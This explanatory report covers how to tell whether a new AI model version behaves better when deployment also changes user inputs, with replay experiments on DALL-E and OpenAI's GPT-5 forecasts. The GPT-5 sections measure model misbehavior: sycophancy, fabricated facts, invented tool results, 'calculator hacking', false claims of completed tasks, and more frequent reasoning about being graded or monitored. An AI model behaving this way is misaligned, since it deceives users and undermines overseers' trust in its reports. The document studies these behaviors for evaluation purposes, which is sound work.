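# Measuring whether a new model version behaves better when deployment changes the data

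## Why a new model version and its data change together

Companies that run AI models for the public replace them often, sometimes several times a year. A release comparison tries to determine whether the new version of a deployed model behaves better than the one it replaced. It might compare how the two versions differ in flattery, false statements, unsafe advice or needless refusals. OpenAI, for example, updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and reported that its work on conversations with people in distress had reduced responses that fell short of its own standard by 65 to 80%.

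A company can compare two model versions by giving both the same messages and comparing their answers. It can also measure the share of bad responses in live traffic before and after the switch, then subtract the first figure from the second. This before-and-after difference is usually the easiest figure to get. Suppose the share of bad responses rises from 2.0% to 2.2% after version 2 replaces version 1. These figures alone cannot establish whether the model got worse, because the users, their requests and the standard for judging responses may all have changed in the same weeks.

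### What moves with a release

The most obvious change is in the inputs. People ask more of a model that can do more, new users arrive, and existing users learn what works. Anthropic's (2026) March report on how people use its Claude models found that uses of Claude.ai had diversified since the previous report, whose data came from November 2025. It also found that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. The trade news site PPC Land reported that the gap between newer users and those who had used Claude for at least six months remained after controlling for the task, the model and the country. Some of that gap may exist because disappointed users leave, rather than because users improve with practice. The cause hardly matters for a release comparison, because the success rate will rise as the user base grows more experienced, even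 if the model stays the same.

Labels, the recorded outcomes or judgments used to score a model, can also change because people act on the model's predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. If a new model rates some of the same people as safe, they get cheaper loans and more of them repay, so the link between an applicant's circumstances and the outcome has changed. Similarly, a clinician who responds to a hospital alert may prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

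The way behavior is judged can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, warns that policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers should not generally compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards. In the same document, OpenAI went from tracking 6 categories of misaligned behavior to tracking 11, and a monitor that covers more categories will tend to find more misaligned behavior.

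The data also changes because of events unrelated to the release, such as the start of a school term, an approaching tax deadline, or a news story that sends people to a chatbot with the same worry. In their literature review *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call such changes exogenous and use the ageing of a hospital's patient population as their example. They call a change endogenous if the deployment itself causes it. A triage system that alters which patients turn up causes an endogenous change in the inputs.

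In practice, these causes occur together. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about being graded or monitored during simulated coding work more often than in its earlier measurement for GPT-5.6. OpenAI took this as a sign that the conversations had changed.

### Four rates instead of two

Some notation helps here. Let r(M, D) be the rate of a behavior when model M answers inputs that people wrote while model D was deployed. The first slot holds the model that answers and the second holds the model that users had in front of them when they typed. With an old and a new version there are four such rates. Here are invented figures for the share of bad responses:

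| | Inputs from the old version's time | Inputs from the new version's time |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| New version answers | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Live traffic gives only r(old, old) = 2.0% and r(new, new) = 2.2%, so the before-and-after difference is +0.2 points. Measuring the other two rates requires replay, which means giving one model the inputs that users wrote for the other. Replay shows that the new version does better on both sets of inputs, halving the rate on the old ones and cutting it by 45% on the new ones, even though the rate in live traffic rose.

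A simple example produces exactly these numbers. Suppose requests are either easy or hard. The old version fails on 1.0% of easy requests and 11.0% of hard ones, while the new version fails on 0.4% and 6.4%. Before the release, 10% of requests were hard; afterwards, 30% were. The new version fails less often on both kinds of request, but more of the requests are now hard, and both versions fail more often on those.

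Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with an old comparison of two kidney-stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had used it for most of the small stones, which were easier to treat.

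There are two ways to divide the +0.2 into a part due to the model and a part due to the data, depending on which one changes first.

- Swap the model first, then the data. The model contributes 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0 and the data contribute 2.2 − 1.0 = +1.2.
- Swap the data first, then the model. The data contribute 4.0 − 2.0 = +2.0 and the model contributes 2.2 − 4.0 = −1.8.

Both sums correctly come to +0.2, but they give different values for the new model's improvement because that improvement depends on what people ask. It is 0.6 points on easy requests and 4.6 on hard ones, so it averages 1.0 when 10% of requests are hard and 1.8 when 30% are. The 0.8 difference is the interaction between model and data, and the order of the swaps determines whether it is counted in the model's effect or the data's.

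Banks face the same difficulty when they explain why this year's loss forecast differs from last year's. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026) show that replacing a forecast's inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole gap, but each input's share generally depends on the order of replacement. They examine one remedy, the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order. In the example above, it assigns −1.4 to the model and +1.6 to the data. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same rule to changes in a machine-learning model's performance, where a part of the data that did not shift gets a share of exactly zero.

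Averaging gives a tidy account but is less useful for decisions. The −1.4 is the improvement on a pool made up half of old inputs and half of new ones, and few people have to choose a model for that pool. Averaging also works only if every mixed run makes sense. Mei and Lin point out that a model version may depend on data in a particular format. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be new inputs full of images that the old version cannot read. In that case r(old, new) has no clear meaning, and only the model-first split can still be used.

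### The fixed-input effect and the total effect

The fixed-input effect is the change in behavior when the new version replaces the old one on the same inputs. In the table it is −1.0 on old inputs and −1.8 on new ones, so anyone reporting it should specify the inputs. The total effect is the change that releasing the new version causes, including any effect through its users. Estimating it requires estimating what the rate would have been in the same weeks if the company had kept the old version.

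That is a question about a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same person or case under a different model or action. Nobody can observe it directly, since the company either released the new version that month or didn't. The four rates in the table don't determine it either, because they are consistent with different assumptions about what would have happened without the release. If the mix of requests would have stayed the same, the old version would have kept failing 2.0% of the time, and the total effect is +0.2 percentage points. If exam season would have raised hard requests from 10% to 30% anyway, the old version would have failed 4.0% of the time, and the total effect is −1.8 points. If exams alone would have raised hard requests to 16%, the old version would have failed 2.6% of the time, and the total effect is −0.4 points.

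How to treat a change in the inputs depends on what caused it. If users bring harder requests because the new version can handle them, their adaptation is a mediator, meaning that the release causes it and it in turn affects the measured rate. It is part of the release's total effect, and adjusting for it removes part of that effect. An exam season that happens to coincide with the change of version is a confounder. It also affects the rate, but the release did not cause it, so the analyst needs to adjust for it.

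People use "confounding" more loosely than this. OpenAI says simulating a deployment on past tasks avoids the "confounding effects" of monitoring real usage. That wording is reasonable for the fixed-input effect, because any change in the inputs distorts the estimate whatever its cause, but user adaptation is not strictly a confounder for the total effect.

The quantity to measure depends on the decision. A team that wants to know whether its new training method made the model more honest needs the fixed-input effect, and so does an outside auditor checking a claim that the model itself improved. Before a release, only old inputs are available for measuring it. A team deciding whether to release needs the total effect, and probably counts as well as rates. If the new version halves the rate of bad responses but doubles the number of conversations, people receive as many bad responses as before.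 A manager deciding how many reviewers to hire for next month needs only the current 2.2% rate and a guess at the traffic, not a causal estimate.

The before-and-after difference is most misleading for deciding whether to roll back a release. The failure rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, but users have also learned to ask harder questions, and the old version fails on 4.0% of their current requests. Restoring it would nearly double the failure rate instead of returning it to 2.0%, at least until users gradually went back to their old habits.

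Developers sometimes publish both kinds of measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o model to 0.052 for its successor, a drop of about 64%. In early tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The similar drops are reassuring, particularly since OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which could have inflated the improvement on similar test messages. But the figures can only be compared roughly, because one is an average score and the other a frequency. Early tests also give users little time to change their habits, so the traffic figures probably include only a small part of any adaptation.

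### Performativity

Machine learning researchers call the feedback between a model and its data performativity. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) defines a prediction as performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. The idea is much older in economics, where Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published forecast would change the economy it described. The 2020 paper added a formal setting for machine learning, and a recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), dates the beginning of the field to that paper.

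The central device is the distribution map. Write θ for a model's parameters. The map assigns to each θ a distribution 𝒟(θ), which describes the data, inputs and outcomes together, that arise once someone deploys that model. Ordinary machine learning takes the distribution as fixed and looks for the model with the lowest average loss on it. Here the loss that matters is the performative risk,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, 𝒟(θ)),

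the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about. If the loss is 1 for a bad response and 0 for any other, risk is just a rate of bad responses. Then r(M, D) is the risk of model M on the data that the map assigns to model D, provided that nothing else has changed in the meantime.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, an earlier survey of the field, split this risk in two. With φ for the model now in use and θ for its replacement,

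PR(θ) = Risk(θ, 𝒟(φ)) + [Risk(θ, 𝒟(θ)) − Risk(θ, 𝒟(φ))].

The first term measures how well the replacement does on today's data. The bracket is the gain or loss from the replacement changing the data. In the invented example, the split is 2.2 = 1.0 + 1.2, which is the model-first split again with the new version's own rate as the starting point. A developer can lower the first term by what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, and the bracket by steering, which means moving people toward data on which the model does well. Steering should worry anyone who reads safety figures, because a chatbot that handles hard questions so poorly that users stop bringing them will show a falling rate of bad responses in live traffic.

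The theory also includes a measure of how strongly the data depend on the model. The map from models to data distributions is ε-sensitive if, for any two models, the distance between their distributions is at most ε times the distance between their parameters. At ε = 0 the data do not depend on the model, the two columns of the table match, and a before-and-after comparison gives the fixed-input effect, provided no unrelated events change the result. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that its own deployment produces. When ε is larger, a stable model need not be the best one available, because a rival might do better on the data that the rival's deployment would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. A company that tests its candidates only on the current model's traffic could go on confirming its current choice indefinitely.

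The basic map omits details that matter for releases. It includes no cause of change except deployment, so it leaves out the effects of exam season. It also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, whenever someone deploys it. On that assumption, a rollback would return the rate to 2.0% immediately, with no period at 4.0%. Researchers have proposed extensions to the basic framework, but the simple version is a poor guide to the first weeks after a switch.

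Labels that depend on the model raise a harder problem because replay cannot recover them. A lender can run a new model on last year's applications to get its predictions, but cannot learn from this whether an applicant who defaulted at a high interest rate would have repaid at a low one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write the missing quantity as E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the expected outcome Y for a person with features x if someone were to set the prediction to ŷ. If the old model was deterministic, all applicants with the same features received the same prediction, so the lender generally cannot use these records to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Some randomness in the predictions would fix this. Under further assumptions, so would a score that changes in steps while applicants' features vary smoothly. In either case, the lender must have recorded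 the model's predictions as well as who repaid.

### Randomization and interference

Bottou and colleagues worked through much of this some years before machine learning researchers began using the term "performative". They studied the engine that places advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search pages, and posed almost the same release question as this report. They asked how the system would have performed if model M\* had replaced model M while the data were being collected, and then asked the same question with the condition "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". The first version concerns the total effect, and the second concerns something close to the fixed-input effect. They knew the condition could never hold, but thought the second question worth asking as long as someone also monitors the reactions it leaves out. For example, an ad engine can always raise this month's revenue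 by crowding the page with ads, but users then learn to ignore ads or go elsewhere.

Replay works only when the analyst knows every step between the model and the measurement. This is easy for an image classifier with correct labels, because the analyst can run the new classifier, compare its answers with the labels, and count the errors. For advertisements, one of the steps is a person deciding whether to click, and no one has a formula for that decision.

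When replay fails, the usual alternative is randomization, which means assigning users to the old or new version at random. Heavy users and people with hard questions are then no more likely than anyone else to get the new version, and both versions are in use during the same exam season. The group on the old version therefore shows, on average, what would have happened to the other group without the change. Randomization accounts for confounders nobody thought of as well as known ones, which sorting by a known confounder such as stone size cannot guarantee.

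Whether a randomized test captures users' reactions to a change depends on what it randomizes. In an experiment on Bing, Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the minimum score an ad needed to appear above the search results. They set the score separately for each results page, regardless of who was searching, so the same person could meet different settings from one search to the next and had little chance to adapt to any of them. From 22 million result pages over five weeks, they estimated the effects of other minimum scores. Their estimate for a cut of about 18% closely matched the results from separate traffic that actually had the cut. By design, these estimates leave out users' reactions to the change. Assigning each user to one version and following them for a couple of months includes those reactions.

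A test that gives each version to a different group of users can still miss part of the effect because of interference, where the version given to one group affects results in another. Bottou and colleagues could divide users cleanly but not advertisers, since many advertisers compete in each auction, and they judged that controlling for both at once was probably impossible. An advertiser whose ads appear under both versions may set a single bid in response to the mixture. If the new version makes clicks less profitable for the advertiser, who then lowers that bid, revenue also falls among users who still have the old version, so the comparison understates the loss.

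## DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3: separating the model from its users' prompts

In the invented chatbot figures, users' new habits hid an improvement in the model, but new habits can also make an improvement look larger than it is. People who get a better model may learn to give it better instructions, so the results improve for two reasons. One experiment separated these effects for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, OpenAI programs that turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the versions, then ran each group's prompts through the other group's model.

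### Ten attempts at the same picture

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data for the experiment in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 1,893 who met their inclusion criteria. Each person saw one of 15 target images, such as a woman with a shopping basket, and had 25 minutes to try to reproduce it. They had to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone who finished earned $4, and those whose best picture ranked in the top fifth earned another $8.

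The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, and did not tell them which one they had. Below, "DALL-E 3" means the group without rewriting unless otherwise noted.

To score a picture, they used CLIP, a neural network that converts an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar lists. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings u and v of the picture and its target,

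cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. Since the same prompt yields a different picture each time, they generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged the scores.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Average scores varied far more between target images, from 0.669 on the hardest to 0.892 on the easiest.

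The DALL-E 3 group also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Nouns and adjectives made up a similar share of the words in both groups (48% and 49%), so the extra length was probably description rather than padding. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) estimated that the gap in scores grew by about 0.0010 with each attempt, from a little over 0.01 at the start to about 0.02 at the end. But the evidence of faster learning is mixed, because they found no consistent difference in improvement between the models when they compared each person's first attempt with their best one.

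Blind assignment matters here because a new version usually has a reputation. Even in a randomized test, people who know they have the latest model may try harder or copy tips from the internet. Participants didn't know which version they had, so they could adapt only to the images they saw.

### Running each group's prompts on the other model

In March and June 2024, some months after the experiment, the researchers resubmitted the prompts from the DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 groups. The models might have changed by then, so they reran every prompt on its original model as well as on the other one, and compared only the new pictures. They lost some data because OpenAI had updated its content filters in the meantime, and some prompts that had worked in December no longer produced enough pictures.

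The results fall into the same four cells as in the chatbot example. Here higher is better, and each figure is the difference from DALL-E 2's result on its own users' prompts.

| | Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | Prompts by DALL-E 3 users |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 draws | 0 | +0.0020 |
| DALL-E 3 draws | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Giving the DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3 raised the score by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Those users wrote their prompts without knowing what DALL-E 3 could do, so this is a fixed-input effect on old inputs. Switching to the prompts that DALL-E 3's own users wrote added another 0.0079, or 48%. The parts do not add up exactly because the researchers estimated them in separate regressions. The split was similar on DreamSim, a measure of image similarity closer to human judgment, with 54% from the model and 45% from the prompts. With scores standardized within each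 target and attempt, 43% came from the model and 56% from the prompts.

The "half" depends on whether the model or the prompts are swapped first. DALL-E 3 users' prompts added only 0.0020 with DALL-E 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the prompts change first, they account for about 12% of the gain and the model for the other 88%. The new model alone contributes 51%, the new prompts alone 12%, and the remaining 37% appears only when both change. The longer descriptions helped only with a model that could follow them, so the first split does not mean that a company could have had half the gain by training people to write better prompts for the old model.

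The data also support the model's part more firmly than the prompting part. The model's part compares the same prompts on two models, which removes differences between people, and chance would almost never produce a result like it (p < 10⁻⁸). The prompting part compares prompts by different people and has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, from a small fraction of the total gain to most of it. The replay was also exploratory. The researchers had mentioned in advance that they might do it, but it was not one of their registered hypotheses.

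The first attempt allows a rough check on the size of the prompting part. Participants didn't know which model they had and had seen no output before writing their first prompt, so first prompts should be equally good in both groups, and the gap on that attempt should come from the model alone. If the model's contribution then stayed constant, only the later growth of the gap would come from learning. Growth of 0.0010 per attempt averages about 0.0045 over ten attempts, which is closer to a quarter of the total gain than to half. The 0.0045 and 0.0079 estimates are noisy enough to be compatible, but the check suggests that some of the 0.0079 could be a chance difference between the two groups of writers.

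### When the system rewrites the prompt

At the time of the experiment, OpenAI's programming interface sent prompts to GPT-4, a language model, before passing them to DALL-E 3. GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, usually by adding detail, and users did not see the changes. In the group that kept this default rewriting, the gain over DALL-E 2 was 0.0069, 58% less than without it. GPT-4 often added details that were absent from the target image, which might make a picture richer but made it a worse copy.

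People in this group also wrote longer prompts than DALL-E 2 users, about as long as those in the other DALL-E 3 group. A company that used prompt length to judge whether users had adapted successfully would have seen about the same increase in both groups, even though one group benefited less than half as much as the other.

The researchers could not switch off prompt rewriting for the comparison group, so they put a hidden instruction before each prompt asking GPT-4 to use it as written. GPT-4 still altered 59% of the prompts, though less heavily, as Jahani and colleagues acknowledged in the 2025 version. The 51% attributed to the model therefore reflects both the image generator and some remaining editing by GPT-4. Comparisons of commercial releases often have this problem, so analysts should at least specify which components changed between versions.

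### A task where prompts mattered less

The published paper adds a second experiment, run in the summer of 2025 with 1,857 participants after exclusions, bringing the total to 3,750. The models, the interface and the pay were the same, but participants designed a logo from a short brief. One brief asked for a logo for a family-owned brewery in Vermont, with a pine tree, hops and barley.

A logo has no target to match, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare pairs of logos and pick the one that better satisfied the brief. From nearly 21 million such comparisons they estimated a strength β for each logo with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into scores. In its usual form, the probability that logo i beats logo j is

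P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

DALL-E 3 users' logos scored 0.8075 higher on average, which on this scale means winning about 69% of the time. Replay attributed 92.7% of the gain to the model and 7.2% to the prompts, though the prompts' share was not statistically significant. The order of the swaps hardly matters this time, because the new prompts made almost no difference on either model. But people had adapted much as before, writing prompts about 25% longer. Automatic rewriting no longer did harm. It was associated with a 3.2% larger score, a difference well within the range of chance.

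The same upgrade, with people from the same recruitment site, gives a prompting share of 48% in one task and 7% in the other. The figure of about half applies to copying a picture under these conditions, and there is no reason to extend it to chatbots or coding tools. Jahani and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the task, because precise instructions help most when there is a precise goal. That is plausible, but the second experiment also took place eighteen months later and used a different kind of score. A judge that checks a logo against a brief with two or three required elements may give little credit for careful extra description. Human raters could not settle the matter, because their agreement on some briefs was no better than chance.

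### Midjourney users and the 73% figure

Lin's working paper *Learning to Prompt* (2025) applies a similar swap to real users of Midjourney, another image generator, covering its change from version 3 to version 4 in late 2022. It attributes 73% of the change in images to changes in prompts, 20% to the AI alone, and 7% to a cross effect of the two. (One sentence in the introduction mistakenly assigns the 73% to the AI, but the abstract and results both assign it to the prompts.) These figures appear to make users far more important than the DALL-E experiments do.

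The percentages measure something else, however. Lin had GPT-4o describe each image in words and converted the descriptions into embeddings. Let Y(M, D) be the embedding for model M with a prompt from version D's time, and let d = Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) be the whole shift from old images to new ones. The share due to the AI is then

[Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)] · d / ‖d‖²,

or how far along that shift the image moves when only the model changes. The prompts' share uses Y(old, new) in the same way, and the cross effect is what remains. These are shares of a change in content, and the new images need not be better for the shares to be large. On the same accounting, with each change made alone from the old starting point, the shares of the quality gain in the DALL-E copying task are the 51%, 12% and 37% given above.

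The old and new prompts also came from different creative sessions. Lin drew 1,000 sessions from each version, took the last prompt from each session, and paired the prompts by similarity, so that robots were compared with robots. But one user's robot in a desert and another's robot in a kitchen would give different pictures even if nobody had adapted, and the calculation would count that difference as a change in prompts. Pairing two sets of prompts from version 3 would show how large this background difference is. Without that baseline, the 73% is at best a rough measure of adaptation.

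Lin's evidence on wording is more convincing because Lin followed the same 500 regular users across the release. Lin compared each user's 50 prompts before the release with the 50 after and found that the average length rose by about 3.3 words, from 19.6. People added terms for colors and photography, which version 4 handled better. They also dropped words such as "realistic" and "detailed", apparently because the new version produced realistic, detailed images without them.

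Adaptation can therefore mean doing less as well as doing more. The formal model in Jahani and colleagues has the same implication, although their first experiment went the other way. They write the quality of a picture as Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort put into the prompt. If each unit of effort costs k, the user's best choice is

x\* = ln(θs/k) / (θs).

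When effort carries only a small penalty, as they assume, x\* falls as θ rises, because a better model gets close to a perfect copy with less help. Under this formula, the prompting part of the gain should be negative. In the copying task, people instead wrote longer prompts and gained from them. An analyst therefore cannot rely on this kind of theory to predict even the direction in which users will adapt.

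### From the experiment to a real release

Each participant in the DALL-E experiments learned one model from scratch, whereas users of a real product bring habits from the old version. In the first days after a release, their prompts may resemble the old ones, which would put the copying gain nearer to 0.0084 than to 0.0164. It is unknown how quickly the gain would rise after that. Participants had little time to learn, with only ten attempts in one sitting, but the bonus for the best picture gave them an unusually strong reason to. At work, adaptation can take months, as it did for the clinicians in Kenya discussed later.

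The interface also kept no memory of earlier prompts, which was unusual. Participants knew this, yet scores dipped on the second attempt in both groups, probably because many people wrote as though the model had access to their first prompt. In an ordinary chat they could have corrected the picture step by step, and a long, self-contained prompt might have mattered less.

The experiment's most important feature for release comparisons is its fixed target, which held constant what people wanted, so the prompting part measures only how they asked for it. A real release also changes what people attempt, like the harder requests in the chatbot example. The experiment's total gain of 0.0164 leaves out that change because everyone was assigned one task.

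A developer could still use the method before a release by running a small blind trial. The developer would randomly assign users to the old or new version for their ordinary work, and the trial would supply some prompts for the second column of the table.

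## GPT-5 releases: replaying past conversations with a new model

Before a release, a developer can only measure the new version on inputs from the old version's time. OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation. It replays recent conversations with the candidate model and uses the rate of bad replies, r(new, old), to predict r(new, new), the rate in live traffic after the release. The forecast will be close if people's requests change only a little. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how well the method had worked for the GPT-5 series. Unlike the DALL-E researchers, they did not randomly assign users to versions, but they could check their forecasts against live traffic.

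### From an old conversation to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from the old model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
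4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, old or new, and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same procedure to the new model's live traffic and compare the rates.

Replay keeps the user's messages, the earlier replies and the grading fixed. The old model wrote the earlier replies, so the new model has to continue a conversation that might have gone differently if the new model had handled it from the start. If the old model misread an earlier request, the new model starts from that misreading.

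A single new reply cannot show how the user would have responded to it. The user might object, rephrase the question or give up, and a small concession by the model might lead to a larger one later. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But those estimates are average rates per reply, so the finding is weaker evidence about harm that builds up over a long exchange.

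### Forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. These were all "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Enterprise accounts, API traffic, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file.

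The researchers tracked 20 categories, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing tool results and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. In GPT-5.4's live traffic, the rates for individual categories ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

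The researchers compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One was based on Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was that each rate would be the same as under the previous model.

Replay and Challenging Prompts both cover nine kinds of harmful content, which makes 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where no model failed any test prompt, so the test predicted no direction. Replay got the direction right all three times, but its forecasts for the old and new models differed by about one reply in 200,000. Without extremism, Replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, but ten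 cases are too few to establish how much better Replay is. Across all 27 cases, including those where little changed, Replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The researchers measured each error by dividing the larger of the forecast and live rates by the smaller, so a forecast of double the live rate and a forecast of half the live rate are both twofold errors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation must arise because some kinds of misbehavior are consistently more common than others, which the previous model's live rates would also reflect.

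### Replay against a forecast of no change

Williams and colleagues preregistered a stricter comparison for GPT-5.4. If a forecast gives a behavior probability p, and graders find it in K of N live replies, the forecast's score is

L = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Replay scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that replay is better).

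Three categories largely determined this result, because the score gives common behaviors much more weight than rare ones. For fabricated facts, replay predicted a rate of 127 per 100,000, but the live rate was 322. The previous model's rate, 268, was much closer. Replay was also much less accurate than the previous rate for calculator hacking. It was much more accurate for lying about tools, where it predicted 198, the live rate was 207, and the previous rate was 65. The other 17 categories nearly cancel out. The test therefore does not support the claim that replay predicts better than assuming no change, but it is also weak evidence that replay predicts worse.

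Replay had a smaller error than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose live rates moved at least 1.5-fold. But selecting those categories favors replay, because it guarantees that "no change" was wrong by at least 1.5-fold in each, and a developer can't select them before the release. Replay had the smaller error in only three of the nine steadier categories.

The preregistered analysis also changed along the way. The researchers filed their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. On April 20, after the release but before they looked at the results, they filed new forecasts from a more realistic version of the replay. They then found two mistakes after seeing the results. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 268, which made "no change" look much worse than it was.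 The p-values moved as follows:

| Analysis of GPT-5.4 forecasts | Replay better than "no change" | Replay better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues caution against treating the final 0.047 as confirmatory. Challenging Prompts scores also had to be converted into live rates, using a separate line for each category fitted to only three earlier models. Replay's advantage may therefore reflect this crude conversion as much as any weakness in the test itself. The only forecasts made entirely before the release did not clearly beat either baseline.

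### Separating changed inputs from an imperfect replay

A forecast can miss because people's requests changed or because the replay differed from the live product. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by comparing three rates:

- the forecast, r(5.4, 5.2), from GPT-5.4 replying to conversation openings from GPT-5.2's time;
- r(5.4, 5.4), from GPT-5.4 replying to openings from its own time, also in replay;
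- GPT-5.4's rate in live traffic.

The forecast's error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / live = [r(5.4, 5.2) / r(5.4, 5.4)] × [r(5.4, 5.4) / live].

The ratio of the two replayed rates isolates the change in inputs, because the model, replay system and graders are the same and only the openings differ. The ratio of r(5.4, 5.4) to the live rate isolates the mismatch between the replay and the product, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. In the invented chatbot example, replay was perfect, so this ratio was 1. In practice, the mismatch was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

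Calculator hacking had the largest error. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Changed inputs account for a factor of at most about 2.5, so the mismatch must account for a factor of at least 8. The forecast also implied an 85% fall from GPT-5.2's live rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled. A forecast within a factor of 2.5 of the live rate would have been at least 14 and so would have correctly predicted an increase. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch arose because they generated replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, and they have since fixed this.

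Changed inputs seem to have mattered more for sexual content in GPT-5.2, the only one of the 13 large changes in the comparison with Challenging Prompts that replay got wrong. On openings from GPT-5.1's time, the replayed rate fell from 56.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 37.8 for GPT-5.2, but the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. In the comparison for the next release, GPT-5.2's replayed rate is 100.3, presumably on openings from its own time. If so, GPT-5.2 resembles the new version in the chatbot example, doing better than its predecessor on the same openings but worse in live traffic.

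That pattern does not rule out GPT-5.2 as a cause. Openings from the period when it was deployed contain its earlier replies, and a model that readily begins a sexual story makes a sexual next message more likely. The openings also reflect seasonal changes and new users. Comparing two sets of openings therefore measures how much the inputs changed, but not how much of that change the release caused. Running GPT-5.1 on GPT-5.2's openings would fill the remaining cell of the four-rate table and indicate whether a rollback would have helped.

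A release comparison can avoid some of the mismatch by replaying both versions. If the replay misses the same fraction of a behavior for each model, the ratio between the models is still correct. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI compared replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It predicted that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and false claims to have completed a task by about 30%. It used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. It also found no calculator hacking, which is encouraging but not conclusive given the earlier 21-fold underestimate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own openings, the median mismatch with live traffic was still 1.5-fold. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay system too much.

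### Variation without a new model

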